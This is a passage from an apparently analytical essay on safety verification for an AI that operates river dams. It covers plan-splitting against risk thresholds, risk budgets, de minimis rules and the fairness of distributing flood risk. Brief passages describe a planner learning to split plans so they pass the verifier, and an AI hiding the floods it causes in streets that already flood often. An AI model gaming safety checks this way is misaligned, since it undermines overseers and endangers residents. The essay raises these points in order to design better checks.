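A limit of 1 in 1,000 on each daily plan allows about a 31% chance of at least one flood in a year, if the days are independent and every plan's risk is at the limit. Yet the same limit would reject plan D, which covers the whole year and has a risk of at most 1%.

### Splitting a plan to pass the test

A planner could use this to get plan D approved by submitting it as twelve monthly plans. If D's risk is the same throughout the year, hourly plans would each carry a risk of only about 1 in 870,000 and would pass even a limit of 1 in 100,000. The dams would do the same things in every case. Dividing a plan like this into enough parts will get it under any limit above zero.

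If developers reward a planner for getting profitable plans approved, and short plans pass more often, the planner may learn to propose short plans even if nobody intended it to.

Splitting a plan can also make a risk disappear from the certificates. The verifier counts only floods that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose Monday's plan fills the reservoir to the brim and ends at midnight with every home dry. On Tuesday it rains, and the reservoir overflows. It would have overflowed even if the AI had done nothing on Tuesday, so the flood doesn't count against Tuesday's plan. It doesn't count against Monday's plan either, because that plan had already ended. A single two-day plan would have had to count it. The specification could instead count everything that happens until the reservoir is back to its usual level against Monday's plan, assuming that the old operators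 take over at midnight.

### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a case about skiers to show that any threshold for acceptable risk runs into this problem. Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a separate group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe that you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save innocent people, but that you must never kill someone who endangers them unknowingly. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

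Suppose your threshold is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The chance that the first skier is innocent is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot him.
2. For the same reason, you ought to shoot the second skier.
3. If you ought to do one thing and you ought to do another, you ought to do both.
4. The chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. This is above the threshold, so you must not shoot both.

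The third and fourth steps contradict each other. Jackson and Smith add that a skilled enough marksman could hit both skiers with a single bullet. The threshold would forbid that shot but allow two separate ones, although the same people would die. A verifier makes the same mistake if it approves two plans separately but rejects them when they are combined into one.

### Replies to the skiers

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) would allow both shots because neither skier alone faces a risk above 5%. This reasoning works only when the two acts endanger different people. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions who needs a different drug for each. The risk from each drug is below the threshold, but the patient takes all three, and the combined risk is above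 it. Similarly, the house by the ford faces the risk from all 365 daily plans. A risk limit for each home therefore doesn't stop a planner from splitting a plan over time.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) relies instead on a ceiling on benefits, with each further benefit counting for less. But this requires a rule for when the count of benefits starts again. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach considers a donor who can give $1,000 to a headache charity at once or in instalments. If the count starts again with each payment, the instalments have more moral value, even though they cure the same headaches.

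In the river example, daily plans correspond to these instalments. With a ceiling of 100 and a flooded home counted as −1,000, a plan worth 95 with a 9% risk of a flood is just worth running. If the count towards the ceiling restarts every morning, the AI could repeat the plan for 50 days, making a flood about 99% likely. But if the count never restarts, a long run of good harvests would leave almost nothing to gain, and the AI could not justify even a tiny risk. Lee-Stronach finds it absurd that all the headaches people cured in the past should make it less valuable to cure one now. He suggests continuing the count for as long as the donor keeps neglecting the same person's more serious claim. For the river, this would mean keeping a running total while the same households bear the risk.

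Tarsney replies that the threshold applies to each choice separately and that a combination of choices has no threshold of its own. He thinks this fits the way duties work, since you shouldn't tell a lie today even to stop yourself from telling five tomorrow. In his view, shooting both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if you could have shot either of them alone. He admits this has a strange result, because if you could only shoot both or neither, the same shot would be a single choice and the threshold would forbid it. His reply doesn't help with the river, because the AI can set the gates differently every day. Even a plan for the whole year would therefore count as 365 choices, and a 31% chance of a flood would be acceptable.

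Patrick Hawley's reply, which Lee-Stronach also discusses, carries over best. Hawley would first rule out every option above the threshold, including combinations of acts, and then choose the best of what remains. You could therefore shoot one skier but not both. Lee-Stronach objects that this can rule out every option. Suppose a doctor has to treat 30 patients, and drug A has a 90% chance of curing each of them and a 10% chance of harming them. Drug B has the opposite chances. The doctor should clearly use drug A, but the chance of harming at least one patient is about 96%, and every other choice is worse, so a 95% threshold would leave the doctor with no permitted option.

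This objection is weaker for the river, where the AI can nearly always do nothing. If the verifier counts only the floods that a plan adds, doing nothing has zero risk and always passes.

### A budget for risk

Engineers apply a limit to combinations of acts by setting a risk budget, a total probability of violation that many actions or plans share. To use one, the verifier needs a way to get from the risks of separate plans to the risk of all of them together. Let F₁ be a flood under the first plan and F₂ a flood under the second. Adding their probabilities counts the cases where both happen twice, so we subtract those cases once:

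P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂)

We can then treat "F₁ or F₂" as one event and add a third plan in the same way. Continuing up to n plans gives:

P(at least one flood) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

This is Boole's inequality, and it holds whether or not the floods are independent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to replace a single risk limit on a series of requirements with separate limits that together add up to no more than the original. If the river's limit is 1 in 1,000 for the year, each daily plan could have an equal share of 1 in 365,000.

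The planner then gains nothing by splitting a plan. If it cuts plan D into daily pieces, the pieces together still use up the risk budget ten times as fast as allowed, and the budget runs out in early February.

A plan uses up its share when it takes the risk, even if no home floods. If the planner got March's share back after a dry March, it could take a risk of 1 in 1,000 every month and reach about 1.2% over the year. The planner can save a share it hasn't used. It can also choose later plans based on how earlier ones turned out, as long as the verifier calculates each plan's risk from the state of the river when that plan starts. If the running total never exceeds 1 in 1,000, whatever happens, the chance of a flood during the year also stays within 1 in 1,000.

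Equal shares are wasteful because some months are more dangerous than others. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits Ono and Williams with introducing the idea of optimising the shares, known as risk allocation. Their method starts with a plan that keeps every step within its share. It then finds the steps that use much less than their share, gives the surplus to steps where the limit restricts the plan, and plans again.

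Suppose each month starts with a risk limit of 1 in 12,000, but the six dry months use only a fifth of theirs. The planner can move the rest to the six wet months, raising the limit for each to about 1 in 6,700. The total is still 1 in 1,000, and the farmers can store more water in spring. The robot paper uses a variant that gives the surplus to steps that are over their limit, because its planner often starts without an acceptable plan.

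Reallocation increases the risk to the people in the homes. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true risk far below the budget. Reallocating the shares raised it close to the budget without making the plan more expensive. For an engineer this is an improvement, but on the river it would mean that the planner had used up an accidental safety margin to increase profit. The risk to residents would still be within the limit, though they might reasonably ask for a stricter one if they had been relying on that margin.

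### When the sum is too high

Boole's inequality gives the exact total risk if no two failures can happen together, and a very close upper bound if failures are rare and independent. For example, if a 1 in 1,000 risk budget is split into 365 equal shares, the true risk is about 1 in 1,000.5. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) argues that the gap between the bound and the true risk is usually on the order of the limit squared, which is tiny for limits below 1%. This assumes that a collision at one moment does not usually imply collisions at others.

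Floods are different, because one storm can last for days. Suppose a storm that comes once in 10,000 years would flood the same home for ten days in a row. Each day has a flood risk of 1 in 10,000, so the sum is 1 in 1,000, but the chance of any flood is only 1 in 10,000. The sum overstates the risk tenfold, so the planner might have to give up a good plan.

*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022), which sets a total risk budget for a robot's journey, suggests sharper bounds by Kwerel, Kounias and Hunter as a remedy. These bounds also use the probability that two failures happen together. For the storm, we subtract the chance of both days flooding for each of the nine pairs of neighbouring days. This leaves 10 − 9 = 1 in 10,000, which is exactly right. This method needs a reliable model of how floods coincide, but the simple sum is safe without one.

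A credal set can make the sum too high in another way. Suppose spring is dangerous under one model in the set and autumn is dangerous under another. A spring plan and an autumn plan each have a risk of 1 in 1,000 under their worst model and almost none under the other. Adding the two worst cases gives 2 in 1,000, but no single model gives a total much above 1 in 1,000. The verifier should therefore add up the risks under each model, then use the highest total.

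### Several operators on one river

Suppose five companies use AI on the same river, and each stays within its own risk budget of 1 in 1,000 a year. Together they could expose the town to a risk of about 1 in 200 a year. A company could also double its allowance by setting up a subsidiary. It seems better to set one risk budget for the whole river and have a single public authority divide it among the companies.

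The philosophical objection to a shared budget is that it makes what one person may do depend on what others have done. Huemer imagines a limit on the total risk of punishing innocent people. If each jury had to count every other jury's risks, it would need ever stronger evidence to convict as the number of trials grew. If jurors counted only their own trials, one jury might convict at 95% certainty, while another needed 99% because it had already convicted someone who might be innocent.

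Tarsney objects to a personal "moral risk budget" for similar reasons. He starts with someone who is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. If a thousand different people each take such a permitted risk, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one innocent person will die. He finds it implausible that one person should not be permitted to take the same thousand risks over a lifetime.

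These objections are strong for trials, since a defendant shouldn't need a better defence just because the court has been busy, but they are weaker for dams. A fishing boat may have to stay in port because other boats have already caught the year's quota, and few people think this is unjust to its owner if the quotas were shared out fairly. The authority could give each company a share of the budget and let companies return what they don't need, much as Ono and Williams's planner moves risk between steps. It should not give the budget to whoever applies first, since one company could use it all in January.

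A shared budget still isn't enough if the operators' plans affect one another. Two dams might each release an amount of water that is safe on its own, but flood the town if they release it on the same night. If the verifier checked each plan as though the other dam were idle, both risk bounds would be wrong, and so would their sum. Either each bound has to hold for anything the other operators are allowed to do, or the authority has to check all the plans together.

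### When the budget starts again and when it runs out

A budget that resets every January lets a planner use a full year's risk in December and another a few weeks later. A rolling limit on any 12 consecutive months would prevent this. A permanent budget would be too strict. Even if the AI used only half of what remained each year, its allowed risk in the tenth year would be about 1 in a million, and later residents could hardly use the river at all. Huemer's courts have the same difficulty, because millions of trials would push the total risk far above the limit even if the courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of that limit.

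Under a renewable budget, risk keeps accumulating over a lifetime. The authority should therefore decide how much risk it would accept over several decades and work back to an annual figure.

Once the risk budget is used up, the AI must do nothing until the next period. To make this safe, the verifier should subtract each plan's full risk from the budget before the plan starts, including the risk of ending it. Otherwise the budget could run out while the reservoir is full, leaving the AI with no approved way to empty it.

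Doing nothing may also be the wrong choice. Suppose a great storm is coming in November, and the AI has a plan that would probably save 11 homes but has a small chance of flooding one that would otherwise stay dry. If the risk budget were already used up, the AI could not carry out the plan. The authority could keep part of the budget in reserve for plans that greatly reduce the total number of floods. The planner should not be able to use this reserve for a better harvest, or the reserve would soon become part of the normal allowance.

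### Ignoring very small risks

Risk analysts use the term "de minimis principle" for ignoring risks below some tiny size, which saves the work of tracking every risk. One objection is that small risks matter when there are many of them or when a great deal is at stake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances as a common mistake in moral reasoning about numbers. It may be pointless to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people.

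Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that the principle fails whether people apply it to small groups or to everyone at once. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. A town of 1,000 people has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing anyone, and might ignore the risk. If all 10,000 such towns do the same, about ten people can be expected to die. The decision therefore has to account for the whole population and for the future, including other chemicals that may be introduced later. But no regulator can foresee all of this, and trying to would add to the work that the principle was meant to reduce.

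The same thing happens when a planner divides time into shorter periods. Barrington points out that ignoring improbable outcomes makes a decision depend on how someone describes the possibilities. A verifier that ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000 will count a 1 in 1,000 risk of "a flood this year" but ignore 365 separate risks of "a flood on this day", each about 1 in 365,000.

There is also no obvious place to put the cutoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to ignore risks if nobody could later tell whether they had caused harm. They reject it with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to people's risk of death, but the risk before exposure differs. If it was almost zero, investigators can identify the victims. If it was 1%, they can only tell that there are more deaths than usual, and if it was 10%, they can't distinguish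 the extra deaths from chance. The rule would ignore only the third substance, even though all three add the same risk. In the river case, it would allow an AI to hide the floods it causes by directing them to whichever street already floods most often.

Their last objection applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. If two playground paints were identical except that one had a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition, such a rule would rate them equally, although the safer one is plainly better. This doesn't count against having a tolerated probability, because an operator can accept a risk and still consider it when choosing between plans. Under a rule like ALARP, the operator would still have to choose the safer of two otherwise equal plans.

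Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a further reply to them. Martin Smith has proposed ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) raises three objections to this version, and Smith answers them and suggests changes in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. His version has a drawback for a verifier: an event can be abnormal without anyone having put a limit on its probability, so there may be no figure to count against the risk budget.

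A verifier needs some way to avoid examining every conceivable accident. It can group the small risks and count them against the budget together. If engineers can show that each of 500 unlikely kinds of accident has a probability below 1 in 10 million a year, then by Boole's inequality the probability that at least one of them happens is below 1 in 20,000. The verifier can subtract this from the year's budget of 1 in 1,000 and stop examining them one by one. If the list later grows to 5,000 kinds, the group uses 1 in 2,000, or half the budget, and the engineers will have to look at some of them more closely.

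## Is a limit on probability fair when risks fall on different people?

A risk budget limits the total chance of a flood, regardless of whose home floods. Suppose a longer river has 1,000 homes along it, and there are three plans for its dams. The ford plan gives one house beside a ford a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding and adds no risk to the others. The scattered plan gives each home an independent 1 in a million chance of flooding. The surge plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding all 1,000 homes at once.

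| Plan | Risk to each exposed home | Chance of any flood | Expected number of flooded homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Scattered | 1 in a million | Just under 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Surge | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

All three plans meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that any home floods. But the surge plan floods, on average, a thousand times as many homes as either of the others, and the ford plan places on one family the same total risk that the scattered plan spreads across 1,000 households.

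A limit on each home's risk would rule out the ford plan, but it can allow a plan that will probably harm someone. Suppose a plan exposes each of a million people to an independent 1 in a million risk of harm. The chance that it harms at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

### Prospects or outcomes

Using the limit on each home means judging a plan ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The alternative is to judge it ex post, by what happens to them. Philosophers have debated this choice mostly within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject.

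Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's example of a worker suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. We should help him, however many millions are watching.

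That example involves no uncertainty. For risky choices, Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends an ex ante version of the theory. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main case, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
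- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, and we know who they are.

Someone who judges ex post would choose vaccine 1, because with vaccine 2 or 3 some children will almost certainly die, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick instead reduces each complaint in proportion to how unlikely the harm is, which makes vaccine 2 the best and vaccine 3 the worst.

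His argument starts with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to her and vaccine 1 is worth 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick vaccine 2, and anyone who cared only about one of the other children would do the same. Afterwards, we could tell all the parents, including those whose child died, that we had done what was best for their child given what we knew.

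A river authority could say this to the people it puts at risk only if they also stood to gain. Under the ford plan, one family carries all the risk, while most of the water may go to farmers upstream. Frick discusses this kind of conflict using a separate case, in which a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue, but the same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, even though the safety work would save two lives on average, because no future miner has nearly as strong a claim.

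With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick agrees that if there are enough future miners, we should let the trapped miner die. He says that contractualism must then be combined with other principles, such as a concern for the total loss of life. Rüger replies that people who judge ex post can use the same principles when their own theory gives the wrong answer, so this is no reason to prefer Frick's version.

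### Does aggregation come back?

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that neither way of judging gives contractualists what they want. If people choose principles knowing only their prospects, each person will prefer the principle with the best expected result for them. When risks are spread fairly evenly, that is roughly the principle with the best total, so contractualists still end up adding gains and losses across people. If people know how things will turn out for them, whoever will suffer most can veto almost anything, which has much the same effect as a limit of zero. Fried allows that ex ante reasoning can differ from simple adding when some people, like the ford family, face much larger risks than others, but she thinks such cases are uncommon.

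Rüger gives an example in which Frick's theory seems to allow adding up different people's harms after all. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is made of weaker glass. You must let him either kill the person in the weak box or fire at the other 25, who would survive with a minor disfigurement. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to protect that person. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and that an unharmed life is worth 10 and a disfigured one 9.5. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Under Frick's theory, you should therefore let the person in the weak box die, although the only change is that you can't see who it is.

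A verifier could make the same mistake. Suppose one of the 1,000 homes has an old drain that will let the river in if the plan is carried out, and the engineers have lost the record of which one. If the world model treats every home as equally likely to have the drain, each has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the plan passes a limit of 1 in 1,000 per home. But if the credal set contains 1,000 models, each placing the drain in a different home, then under every model a particular home is certain to flood, and the plan fails. The modeller's choice of how to represent ignorance therefore decides whether a plan known to flood someone's home is allowed.

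Steuwer's theory suggests a way to make that choice. It draws on a series of cases from Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, in which a government can stop a deadly comet in one of two ways. The first would cost a Florida man, Bob Johnson, his leg. The second would put 40 million Californians in danger, in one of three forms:

- In Dust, a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is.
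- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian at random to be killed.
- In Guns, each Californian has a gun pointed at them, which fires with a probability of 1 in 40 million, independently of the others.

Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer agrees about Dust, because someone there is already certain to die if the government chooses California, even though nobody can name them. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel spins, so Steuwer would allow the government to choose California. For the river, this means different possibilities for facts already settled, such as the position of the drain, belong in separate models, while next year's storms can have probabilities within each model. That seems a good rule for a verifier, since otherwise losing a record could make a plan easier to approve.

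### Discounting by the chance that anyone is harmed

Otsuka's approach gives more weight to unidentified victims. The Californian who would die in Wheel is a real person who would suffer the whole harm, so counting that death in full doesn't mean adding up millions of trivial complaints. Steuwer's version for cases like Guns reduces the victim's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed, rather than by the much larger chance that any given person escapes. Guns has a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. The worst-off Californian's complaint therefore keeps 63% of its strength, compared with one 40-millionth on Frick's count.

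The original limit on the chance that any home floods follows much the same reasoning as Otsuka's, while a limit on each home's chance of flooding follows Frick's. If we apply Otsuka's reasoning only to the household that ends up worst off, we can still miss a difference between the scattered and surge plans, because that household's chance of being flooded is about 1 in 1,000 under both. The household that ends up second worst off also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance under the surge plan, but only about a 1 in 2 million chance under the scattered plan.

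Steuwer uses an example from Victor Tadros to ask whether these further complaints should count. One option is certain to kill one person. The other has a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two, so both options kill one person on average. If only the worst-off person's complaint counts, the second option is better. People who especially dislike large accidents may prefer the first.

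### Agreeing to a risk and being its victim

A plan includes the AI's reactions to later events, so it can also contain a decision to harm a particular person. Suppose the plan requires the AI to open the east gate and flood the house by the ford if the reservoir comes within a metre of the top. In January, the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000, but if it does happen, the AI will be deliberately flooding a family's home.

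Fried discusses a similar pair of cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, since everyone's chance of survival goes up. But Kamm thinks the town must not fit its ambulances with a device that stops the driver from braking for a pedestrian, even if the five patients will die if the driver brakes. By the time the driver would brake, the pedestrian has nothing to gain from the arrangement, whatever they agreed to earlier.

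Fried doubts that certain and uncertain harm really differ. A gun held to someone's head could misfire, so even pulling the trigger only imposes a very large risk. The harm from an act can also seem certain or uncertain depending on how the act is described. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and 10 million people receive it, each of them takes a tiny risk, but we can expect ten deaths.

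Her objection works against any rule that applies only when harm is certain, because a small chance of escape would be enough to avoid the rule. But it doesn't show that only the January figure matters. When the reservoir is nearly full, the operators know whose home is about to flood and may still be able to open another gate. So the verifier could also check the plan's response at that point, much as it could check the limit after a lottery has picked a plan.

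### Fair chances

Suppose a storm will flood one home, on either the east or the west bank, and the dam operators decide which. If only the final outcome matters, flooding the east bank home is as good as tossing a coin, because one home floods either way. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives both sides a fair chance. He was criticising John Harsanyi's argument that society should rank risky options by expected utility, as a rational individual does.

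Diamond's point shows why risks can be unfair even when the number of victims stays the same. But a coin toss doesn't make the resulting flood less of a violation, so it is better suited to choosing between plans that each meet the limit than to getting a bad plan approved. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* separates the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, and combines both with the number of lives lost in a single measure.

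### Equal risks and large accidents

Making everyone's risk more equal can make large accidents more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved this for independent risks in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Here are four ways of exposing two people to a risk of death, each with an expected 0.2 deaths:

| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for one person, none for the other | 80% | 20% | 0% |
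| 10% each, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% each, never together | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% each, always together | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Keeney's conflict is between the first two rows. When the risks are independent, the chance that both people die is the product of their individual risks. If the total risk is fixed, this product rises as the risks become more equal. Someone who prefers equal risks should therefore choose the second row and accept a 1% chance that both people die, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophes should choose the first, where one person carries all the risk.

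*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* tested whether people prefer to equalize risks or to avoid catastrophes. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person out of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. Keeney had shown that anyone who prefers equal risks should choose the independent risks. The paper's survey suggested that most people would rather avoid a catastrophe, at least in choices of the kind it studied. That preference favors the certain death, because the independent risks could kill many people. A limit on the probability of any death would favor the independent risks, because in a large group they have only about a 63% chance of killing anyone.

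*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that the conflict depends on the risks being independent. In the table's third row, the two people face equal risks but never die together, so this row is fairer than the first without being more catastrophic. The fourth row is as fair as the third but far more catastrophic. The paper proves that if two people's individual risks stay fixed, a higher correlation between them always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

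In the river example, drawing lots to decide which bank takes the overflow would resemble the third row, while having both banks rely on the same levee would be closer to the fourth. An AI told only to equalise the homes' risks could choose either. Other ideas of fairness can conflict even with two people. Fishburn (1984) examined six in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* and worked out which are compatible.

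### Whose advantage?

So far we have compared the risks and ignored who benefits. Sven Ove Hansson's principle of equitable risk-taking covers both the risks and who benefits. He reaches it in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) by revising a series of simpler rules.

The first rule would allow any risk that brings a greater benefit to someone. It would let a factory endanger its neighbours as long as enough people elsewhere made money. The second would require the benefit to go to the person at risk. That would stop almost all driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass. The third lets people accept the same risk from one another, so drivers who endanger each other may all drive if they all gain. But it doesn't cover people who face different risks. You might live near a factory whose product you never use, while its customers live near a factory that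 makes something you need. Hansson's fourth rule therefore applies to the whole social system of risks and benefits, which must leave each person better off.

Even this would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that everyone gets a fair share of the advantages.

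A bargained plan meets only part of this standard. If we subtract expected flood losses from each group's gains, the Nash bargaining solution never leaves a group worse off than doing nothing, but it can leave a household worse off. Suppose a plan brings each of the town's 1,000 households a gain of 1, and each household counts a flood as a loss of 2,000. Under the ford plan, the family by the ford has an expected loss of 2, so it is worse off by 1, while the town as a whole gains 998. A council bargaining for the town would accept this plan. The scattered plan gives the town the same total, but each household gains 0.998. Under the surge plan, every household is worse off by 1, so the council would refuse.

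Bargaining household by household would fix this, though it would give every household a veto. It still wouldn't show that the shares were fair, because Nash's rule doesn't put the farmers' gains and the town's gains on a common scale, and we need such a scale to say who has received too little. The starting point may also be unfair. If the old dam routine flooded one street every few years, a small improvement would count as a gain for that street even if everyone else did much better.

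Hansson's rule also applies to the whole system, so one plan could reasonably put the ford family at a disadvantage if other plans made up for it. To check this, the river authority would need to record each household's risks and benefits across all the plans it approves.

### Testing the remedies

Here is how four numerical tests treat the three plans and the plan that exposes a million people, counting each harmed person as one flooded home. The per-home limit is 1 in 10,000, and the limit on expected harm is 0.01 flooded homes. The size-dependent limit, which works like an F-N curve, allows a 1 in 500 chance of flooding at least one home but only a 1 in 50,000 chance of flooding ten or more.

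| Test | Ford | Scattered | Surge | A million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-home limit | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Expected harm | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Size-dependent limit | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Per-home and size-dependent limits together | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The per-home limit protects the family by the ford but doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. It would also allow a version of the surge plan with a 1 in 20,000 chance of flooding all 1,000 homes at once.

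The limit on expected harm accounts for how many people are harmed, but it treats the ford plan and the scattered plan the same. It would also treat a 1 in 100 chance of flooding one home the same as a 1 in 100,000 chance of flooding 1,000. Hansson gives a starker example of what minimising expected harm can require. A chemical factory has a gas leak, and a repairman who goes in to fix it has a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman in means an expected 0.9 deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

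The size-dependent limit is the only one of the three single tests that treats one large flood as worse than many small ones. But it allows a plan that puts the full 1 in 500 risk on the family by the ford. It also needs an accurate model of how floods coincide. If the verifier wrongly treated the surge plan's floods as independent, it would put the chance of ten or more flooded homes at about 1 in 9 million instead of the true 1 in 1,000.

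Compensation can change who bears the cost of a flood, though it doesn't change any of these probabilities. If a flood does £50,000 of damage to each home it reaches, the expected loss is £50 for the ford family and 5p for each home under the scattered plan. Paying the ford family £50 in advance would be easy, but sending out 1,000 payments of 5p would cost more than the payments themselves. Under the surge plan, a fund that pays only after a flood might have to pay out £50 million at once.

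Paying victims afterwards also requires identifying them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 homes flood in a typical year even without the plan. The scattered plan adds one flood in 1,000 years, and nobody could tell which one. The authority could pay every flooded household, but this would cost about £1 million a year for a plan whose expected damage is £50 a year.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. On that view, if the risk was justifiable to them when they faced it, their bad luck gives them no further complaint. This counts against judging a risk only by people's prospects beforehand, since a family whose home is flooded seems to have a claim to compensation even if the plan was reasonable. For unemployment, a different kind of loss from AI, ARIA suggested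 in its 2024 call for proposals that insurance for particular sectors or occupations might help.

Combining the per-home and size-dependent limits gives the best results in the table, because only the scattered plan passes both. Pricing the remaining risk and compensating the most exposed households would improve the combination further. Keeney's conflict remains for plans that pass both limits, because the planner may still have to choose between a more equal spread of risk and a smaller chance of a joint flood.

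The two limits also don't account for who gets the water. A household with a flood risk just under 1 in 10,000 might gain nothing from a plan that makes people on the opposite bank rich, and the plan could still pass. To catch this, the authority would have to compare each household's gain with its expected loss, which requires knowing how bad a flood would be for the people who live there.
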